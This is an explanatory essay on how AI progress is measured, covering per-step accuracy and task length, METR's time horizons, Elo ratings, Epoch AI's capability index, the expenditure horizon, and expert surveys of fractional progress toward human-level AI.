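Solving the formula for the number of steps gives the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. If a task fails at the first mistake, a model that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% success rate on tasks of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. The first increase in p is nine percentage points and the second is only 0.9, but each makes the tasks about ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the task length is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

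The same steady improvement can therefore produce three different curves:

| Period | Accuracy per step | Ten-step tasks completed | Length completed half the time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 70.7% | 3% | 2 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 18% | 4 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 42% | 8 |
| 4 | 95.8% | 65% | 16 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 81% | 32 |

Accuracy per step improves more and more slowly, the score on ten-step tasks follows an S-curve, and the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to argue that progress can seem to slow on tests made of short tasks while models become able to complete much longer ones.

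Researchers also tested how well models carry out many easy steps. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake.

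The models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not.

In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If each model's accuracy were the same at every step, those results would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would produce a fivefold difference in task length. The task is artificial, however, because it has only one correct plan and the scoring gives no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake, which is often possible in real work.

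In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied a similar idea to METR's results, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, it has a *half-life*. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

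In February 2026 Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The value of k matters most for work that requires high reliability. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, the tasks it completes 99% of the time would last about nine minutes with a k of 1, but only half a minute with a k of 0.6. These figures are very uncertain, because another curve that fits the data slightly better gives task lengths at 99% reliability about 20 times as long as Hamilton's.

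A failure rate may also seem to fall only because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, even though the rate is constant within each kind, as Ord had warned in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 28% of four-hour tasks overall. If its overall failure rate were constant, it would complete 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 13%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier kind.

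In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that curves of success against task length that seem to show a falling failure rate during a task are also compatible with a constant or rising one. Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A model can therefore complete longer tasks either by making fewer mistakes on short tasks or by losing less accuracy when the task gets longer.

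## Scales with no upper limit: Elo ratings, capability indices and time horizons

A percentage score cannot track AI progress for long, because each benchmark covers only a short stretch of it. A model that scores 95% on one test may score 5% on a harder replacement, and the percentages alone cannot show whether going from 5% to 10% on the new test is a larger improvement than going from 90% to 95% on the old one. The logarithm of the error rate can fall without limit in theory, but on a 500-question test the smallest error rate above zero is 0.2%, and mistakes in the answer key usually stop measurable improvement before that point.

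Elo ratings, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have no maximum score. Elo ratings are based on an AI system's results against opponents, the Epoch Capabilities Index on its results across benchmarks of varying difficulty, and METR's time horizon on how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, come from chess. A player who leads an opponent by *d* rating points has an expected result of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Dividing the expected result by 1 minus the expected result gives the player's winning odds.

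| Rating lead | Expected result | Winning odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

On the Elo scale, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, whatever the starting rating. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent whose rating never changes and gains 50 points a year. Its odds grow by a third each year and tenfold in eight years. Its expected score is 76% after four years, 91% after eight and 99% after 16. Plotted over time, the same improvement is a straight line in Elo points, an exponential curve in odds and a flattening curve in expected score.

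The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any predictions, so a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000. Odds can be compared as ratios, however, and an extra 120 points or so doubles a player's odds against every opponent.

Elo rating gaps reflect the odds of winning, which depend on the game as well as on the players' skill. Gregory Lewis, who argued in 2026 that no current measure of AI capability has equal intervals, notes that the stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football. The same advantage in skill can therefore produce a larger rating gap in tennis. The best chess programs draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side, and the rating gaps then depend partly on which positions the organisers choose.

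Leaderboards such as LMArena calculate Elo-style ratings for language models from the votes of users who compare two answers. A lead of 400 points means that users prefer one model's answers ten times as often as the other's. If one model's answers are always slightly clearer, users may still choose them nearly every time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's capability index replaces the opponent in Elo with a benchmark. Its *Methodology* gives the formula as score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the slope and σ(x) is the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When α is 1, this is the Elo formula in different units, and one unit of C − D equals about 174 Elo points.

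The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

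Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%. With a slope of 1, B is two units above A, because σ(2) is 0.88. B scores 12% on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is two units above B. If model C scores 50% on the new benchmark, C is four units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

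A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula reproduces the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because so few results would not have linked them closely enough to the other models. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not force the index to rise in a straight line over time.

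Capability (C) and difficulty (D) affect the predicted scores only through their difference. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, whereas Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

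GPT-5 scored 66% higher than GPT-4 on the 2025 scale (2.65 against 1.60) and scores 19% higher on the current scale (150 against 126), but neither percentage is meaningful. Comparisons between gaps change less from one scale to the other. The step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on the 2025 scale, and about a fifth as large on the current one. That difference comes from newer data and a different fitting method, not the change of units.

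Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate as the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

A single number also does not show specialisation. Some Claude models did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their capability scores predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though every model's answers would stay the same.

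### METR's time horizon

The time horizon uses almost the same formula, with individual tasks in place of benchmarks and human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for the leading models of early 2025 and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

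METR first times skilled professionals on its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR lacked usable timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on expert judgment instead, as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time.

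Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) to each AI's results (METR, 2026), where t is the human time for the task, p is the AI's chance of success, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

Take an AI with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 1 (using natural logarithms). Each doubling of task length halves its odds of success:

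| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon. If β were 0.6, those tasks would be only a tenth as long as the horizon, or 12 minutes.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

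METR fits one curve to tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so results on easy tasks can affect the time horizon in unexpected ways. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. With those failures removed, the best-fitting curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, reduced the same model's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

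Estimates at higher success rates are even less reliable. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that METR's figures for 80% success are about ten times too high, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignore variation in difficulty. When METR tried other curves, however, the 80% figures often rose, by up to a factor of two. At 99%, even a small share of faulty tasks would ruin the measurement. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no AI could reach 99% success at any task length, and every model's 99% time horizon would be zero (METR, 2026).

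Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect doubling times less than they affect time horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, all the time horizons would double and their rate of growth would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between people's times moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

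An error that grows with task length would distort the growth trend more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Lewis objects that none of these scales is an interval scale of capability. Inferring a person's or a model's real ability from a test result takes two conversions, first from the result to whatever the test measures, and then from that to the ability people care about. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the higher scorer is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. Elo handles the first conversion well, but rating points measure ability only where winning is the ability people care about.

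The shape of the assumed S-curve determines how far apart the models are on the index. On the standard curve, going from 50% to 73% is as large a step as going from 73% to 88%. On an S-curve with thicker tails, which METR tried as an alternative for its time horizons, the second step is almost twice as large as the first.

Lewis considers this a minor problem for the shape of the index, since changing the curve mostly alters fine detail. A bigger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that current models can almost do, so the distances on the index partly reflect those choices. Lewis suspects this contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

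The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis found that its logarithm rises almost linearly with the simple percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling corresponding to about six percentage points. If a model that completes 50% of the tasks has a time horizon of one hour, models that complete 56%, 62% and 68% would have time horizons of about two, four and eight hours. Steady gains in the percentage of tasks completed therefore look like accelerating progress when measured in hours.

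The formula explains most of this. The ability it estimates is log h, and when every model takes the same tasks, the total score nearly determines that ability. The exponential doesn't come from the formula alone, however, because METR measured the human times separately, and they range from seconds to many hours.

Lewis thinks the reason lies in how people work. The time a person needs may grow by a constant factor with each equal step in difficulty, so a steady gain in ability would make exponentially longer tasks possible. On tasks from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside professionals, though few people would call them ten times as capable. Knowing the code must explain much of that gap, but a "two-hour task" still takes two hours only for a particular group of people.

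If the time horizon measured an amount of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would outweigh all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes. (METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, before a correction in March.) In doublings, the step is about 1.3. On Epoch AI's capability index it is five points, from 150 to 155, compared with 24 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

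This pair exaggerates the effect. With only the private tasks, the step to Opus 4.6 would be roughly half as large as all the growth before it. But the argument doesn't depend on one noisy estimate, because in any series that doubles, the latest doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. If that seems absurd as a description of capability, then capability must grow more slowly than the time horizon.

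### Equal multiples, unequal difficulty

Counting doublings instead of minutes avoids Lewis's absurd result, but it requires each doubling of human time to make tasks harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's curve assumes. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AIs' successes and failures, and used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time.

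Over most of the range, task difficulty rose almost evenly with the logarithm of the time humans took, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, an AI with a 15-minute time horizon may be only slightly better at tasks of every length than one with a four-minute horizon.

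A flexible curve can always follow existing data more closely than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested its predictions. They divided the families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions of their method beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. METR had tried flexible curves without success, but it fitted a separate curve to each AI, whereas Nguyen and Fithian used one shape for all of them. Most of the improvement came from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the flexible curve comes from the combined results.

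Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After they adjusted the ability scale's zero and unit, the points almost coincided with the logarithms of METR's published time horizons (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's line therefore summarises success across the whole set of tasks very well, but it is less reliable as a guide to the exact length of task an AI completes half the time, particularly between 2 and 30 minutes.

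The relationship between task length and difficulty could bend again for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian studied no task longer than 30 hours, and they see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising evenly beyond that. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and Faisal reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Whether those doublings are as hard to achieve as earlier ones depends on how difficulty rises with the time people need to complete the new tasks.

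### What human time is good for

METR defends the time horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people and to estimate the rate of improvement. Most people can picture a task that takes an hour, but an index score of 142 means nothing without other scores to compare it with. Because time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, even rough estimates reveal the trend. METR says it makes little difference whether the time horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, was half a second or three seconds. Reaching Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about 16 doublings from half a second and about 14 from three seconds.

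This defence is sound for the claim that AI can complete tasks that take people twice as long, which needs no theory of capability. A claim about usefulness needs further evidence because, as METR notes, doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

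The claim also applies only to similar tasks. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks, and estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR (2026) also acknowledged that when it enlarged its task set to 228 tasks, the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties and so reflected a slightly different trend.

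Rankings are safer than distances because rescaling can change the distances between scores but not their order. Lewis accepts that higher scores are evidence of higher ability. People can often rank gaps as well, even without a unit of measurement. In Lewis's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger.

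Lewis compares today's AI measurement with early thermometry. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, so thermometers made with them gave different readings between their fixed points until physicists had a theory of temperature to correct them. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability, and their scales differ far more.

### Money as the unit

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress for the public, because every dollar is worth the same and zero dollars means no money. A doubling of unemployment should plainly worry people, but it is unclear whether an index score of 300 should.

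However, money measures the effects of AI, which also depend on many other things. If an AI company halves its price and customers buy twice as much, they get twice as much work done while its revenue stays the same. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment have been hard to detect. METR's studies of software developers estimated changes in productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats, while the time horizon rose from about one hour to five.

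Prices are also a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices. According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model completed it. METR had expected price to be a decent substitute for the hours an engineer would need, and does not know why there was no correlation.

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an AI agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget in dollars at which the agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget can include the cost of running experiments, which the time horizon excludes. The measure also counts partial improvement instead of scoring each attempt as a pass or a fail.

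METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR interviewed two leading contestants and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

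Six AI models then each had up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, although the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain.

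The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The expenditure horizon is measured in dollars, a familiar unit, but it is sensitive to the assumed cost. Raising that cost tenfold raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, even though the models' results were the same at every assumed cost. METR describes the ranking of the two models as roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 ranks higher at the lowest cost. Agents tend to find their improvements early and then stall, so a small change in the human rate can move the crossing point a long way.

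The expenditure horizon exists only while agents outperform people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. If agents come to deliver more improvement than people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and there will be no horizon to report. METR suggests that researchers could then measure agents by the dollars they need for each 1% improvement, as it already does for people.

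## Progress as a percentage of the distance to human ability

Researchers can also measure progress by asking experts how far their field has come, without using a test. If a field was at A when a period began, is at B now and would match human ability at C, its *fractional progress* over the period is (B − A)/(C − A). Dividing the length of the period by that fraction gives the time it would take to get from A to C at the same average speed.

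### Hanson's question

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, estimated progress this way at an AI conference in the summer of 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012), he guessed that the parts of AI that use probability had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had spent twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Hanson kept asking experts he met the same question until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects their answers. The last column of the table below extends each answer in a straight line.

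| Asked | Field and expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Reaches human ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell) | 5% | steady | 2392 |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan) | 10% | steady | 2192 |
| 2013 | Computer-assisted training (Wendy Hall) | under 1% | – | after 3993 |
| 2013 | Natural language processing (Claire Cardie) | 20% | – | 2093 |
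| 2014 | Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | under 1% | faster | after 3994 |
| 2014 | Early vision processing (Timothy Meese) | 5% | slower | 2394 |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning (Francesca Rossi) | 10% | slower | 2195 |
| 2015 | Big data analysis (David Kelley) | 5% | faster | 2395 |
| 2016 | Language (Henry Kautz) | 10% | faster | 2196 |
| 2016 | Robotics (Jeff Legault) | 5% | faster | 2396 |
| 2017 | Human-understandable explanation (Thore Husfeldt) | under 0.5% | – | after 5997 |

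Mitchell's estimate of 5% in twenty years implies that the whole distance would take 20/0.05, or 400 years. Twenty of those years had passed by 2012, which left 380. Hanson concluded that if 5–10% in twenty years was typical, human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, "at current rates of progress".

Because the method divides by the answer, small differences between low answers can change the forecast greatly. Lowering 5% to 4% adds 100 years, and lowering 1% to 0.5% adds 2,000. The experts' answers were not nearly that precise. Cardie put language at 20% in 2013 and Kautz put it at 10% three years later, which moves the date by a century. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling) had passed human ability twenty years earlier, while Rossi put the closely related field of constraint reasoning at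 10%.

Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier. If a field set out in 1992 to solve ten equally hard problems and has solved one, it has covered 10% of the distance. But if the solved problem has since become its own field, specialists in that field could truthfully report 100%. Hanson's rule was meant to prevent people from redefining a field in hindsight to include only its successes.

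No expert reported acceleration in 2012 or 2013, but four did from 2014 on. Three of them gave dates: Kelley placed it in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the previous five. All three periods start between 2011 and 2013, around the time of AlexNet's success in image recognition. Hanson's own answer also depended on the time span. He saw a steady pace over twenty years but thought one could fairly call it a slowdown over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probability in AI had been such a large advance.

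### Careers as windows

In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers answered a similar question. They named the area they had worked in longest, gave the number of years they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to human ability it had covered since they started. Each estimate therefore covered as many years as the respondent had worked in the area.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extends both sets of answers in a straight line and counts the years remaining from 2020. If a respondent had seen 10% of the distance covered in five years, the whole distance would take 50 years. Subtracting the five years already worked and the four from 2016 to 2020 leaves 41.

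| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

Hanson asked only people with about twenty years' experience, so the last row is the fairest comparison. Experience seems to explain part of the gap between the surveys, but 142 years is still far less than 372.

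The choice of fields may explain some of the rest. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers, whereas Hanson had also asked about analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. The survey also lacked Hanson's rule about old definitions, and many respondents gave their area as "machine learning" or "deep learning". Those broad answers implied a median of 32 years to human ability, against 44 for narrower areas such as robotics. This is odd because machine learning as a whole should not reach human ability before its parts do.

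AI Impacts gives two possible reasons why newcomers' answers imply shorter waits. Progress may have accelerated, so that short careers contain mostly fast years, or newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent work. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was faster in the second half of their time in the field. This fits real acceleration, but people who overrate recent work would give the same answer, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

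A researcher with twenty years in a field who reports 12% progress implies a wait of about 142 years, while one with five years who reports 15% implies about 24 years. Acceleration alone doesn't quite explain this difference. Even if both worked in the same field and all of the veteran's 12% had come in the last five years, the newcomer should have reported only 12%.

The real respondents, however, worked in different fields, and only eight had twenty years' experience. The median of eight answers lies between the fourth and fifth, so one or two different people could have changed it a lot. A better test would be to ask the same people years later whether they still rated the earlier period as highly. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contacted the 2016 respondents again, partly to compare their answers over time.

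### The question repeated

The 2022 and 2023 surveys both kept the question about fractional progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median projection of 19 years in the 2023 survey.

The corresponding figure in 2016 was 40 years (36 from 2020, plus four), which put the projected date at 2056. If fields advanced in a straight line and everyone judged them consistently, that date would not have changed, but it moved earlier, to about 2042. This is consistent with acceleration, but a change in who answered could have the same effect. The typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, and in 2016 people with shorter careers tended to give shorter projections. An influx of newcomers would therefore make the median date earlier even if nobody's view of the field had changed.

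Most respondents continued to report acceleration:

| Survey | Second half of career faster | First half faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

Grace and colleagues note that when progress is accelerating, a straight-line projection should overestimate how long each area will take to reach human ability. They also warn that no particular share of areas has to reach human ability before AI as a whole does. Some areas are defined by a method, such as reinforcement learning, and others by a result, such as speech recognition. If one method succeeded at everything, the areas built on other methods could remain far from human ability permanently.

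The 19-year figure is close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly how long it would take machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because the direct answers depended heavily on wording. The answers implied 17 years among people who named a year for a given probability, and 34 among people who gave a probability for a given year. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast was 93 years.

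Another round ran in 2024 with almost identical questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described its results as "coming soon" in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025).

### What 372 more years would bring

In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, argued against extending such estimates in a straight line. Their example is one dollar invested at 10% a year, with a goal of $10 billion. The investment takes about 217 years to reach $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, and only about 24 more to reach $10 billion, for a total of about 241. An investor who extended a straight line from the first 217 years would expect the goal to take more than 2,000 years.

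Counting in powers of ten avoids the mistake. One dollar has to grow tenfold ten times, so a tenth of the way is $10. The investment reaches $10 in about 24 years, which implies a total of about 240 years, and that is roughly right. Hanson's experts weren't told to count this way, so an answer of "5%" could be measured in equal amounts of ability or in equal multiples of it. Extrapolating in a straight line works only on a scale where progress is steady.

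Xu and Shulman's case against the 372-year estimate has five steps:

1. A straight-line forecast assumes that the future will resemble the years behind the estimate.
2. In those years, the computing power available to AI researchers grew exponentially.
3. Another 372 such years would therefore bring an astronomical amount of computing power.
4. Human-level intelligence cannot require that much, because evolution produced it with far less.
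5. The fraction of the distance covered must therefore rise faster as computing power grows, and most of it must come late.

The third step extrapolates two trends. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year for 372 years and AI's share of it stays the same, spending on the largest training run rises by a factor of more than 10^5. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys 10^48 times as much. Together, these trends give the largest run about 10^53 times more computing power. Training GPT-3, which Xu and Shulman took as the frontier, used about 10^23 operations, so the largest run would use about 10^76.

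Xu and Shulman acknowledge that this extrapolation goes past physical limits. They left out the growing share of the economy spent on AI, and including it would have made the total even larger.

The objection is much weaker against shorter estimates. Over the veterans' 142 years, the same trends lead to about 10^43 operations, which Xu and Shulman call "more arguable but still extremely high". Over the 36 years implied by the whole 2016 survey, operations increase only about 10^5-fold, to 10^28, which is not absurd. Xu and Shulman object to the shorter estimates for a different reason. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and they argue that spending could not keep up that pace for 30 years.

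They base their positive claim, that progress is *late-loaded*, on evolution. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's time span had passed, and human brains have less than ten times as much tissue as theirs. Yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 90% of the way to human ability. People seem to place most of that distance in the last stretch.

If progress accelerates, a field can reach human ability much sooner than it would at a constant rate. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in two decades. At a constant rate, it would need another 380 years to cover the rest. If each decade instead brings twice as much progress as the one before, successive decades contribute about 1.7%, 3.3%, 6.7%, 13%, 27% and 53%, and the field reaches human ability in less than 40 more years.

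But in that example, the second decade brings twice as much progress as the first, which experts should have noticed. The experts Hanson asked in 2012 reported a steady pace. Their answers are evidence against smooth doubling, but not against an acceleration that had barely begun, which several of the later answers describe.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The argument's fourth step matters only if computing power is what limits progress. Researchers might not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing power, and might need centuries to find the right ideas. In that case, the absurd amount of computing power available in 2392 would be no reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because it would have built up during the search for ideas and human-level AI would not require it.

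Surveys offer some evidence on this. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2022 how much less progress they would have expected in the past if one input had grown more slowly. The median answers were:

| Imagined change | Less progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
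| Half as much research effort | 25% |

Respondents thought cheap hardware mattered most, but not by much. The answers are also rough. When the 2023 survey repeated the questions, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood them.

The inputs are hard to separate because, as Hanson has suggested, better hardware may drive better algorithms: researchers can explore many ideas only once computers are fast enough. He has also restated three centuries of AI progress as about twenty doublings of the world economy. If progress follows hardware and economic growth, Hanson cannot easily use the bottleneck reply, and his estimate implies the enormous inputs that Xu and Shulman calculated.

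A forecast tied to inputs can also move later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of METR's time horizon with OpenAI's past spending on computing power and the company's projections to 2030. Accounting for slower growth in that spending moves the forecast for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative, and both dates already look late. Faisal reported a time horizon of one working week in November 2026, and reaching a working month would take about two more doublings, or seven months at the recent pace.

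### The estimates in late 2026

Extending the estimates Hanson collected to 2026 lets us compare them with what AI does now. Cardie's estimate puts language 33% of the way from its 1993 starting point to human ability. Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie in 2014, telling Hanson that machine translation and speech recognition had become usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. By late 2026, language models could follow written instructions through software tasks that take a person a week. Hong found that they still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, but 33% is too low to be a believable estimate of their command of language.

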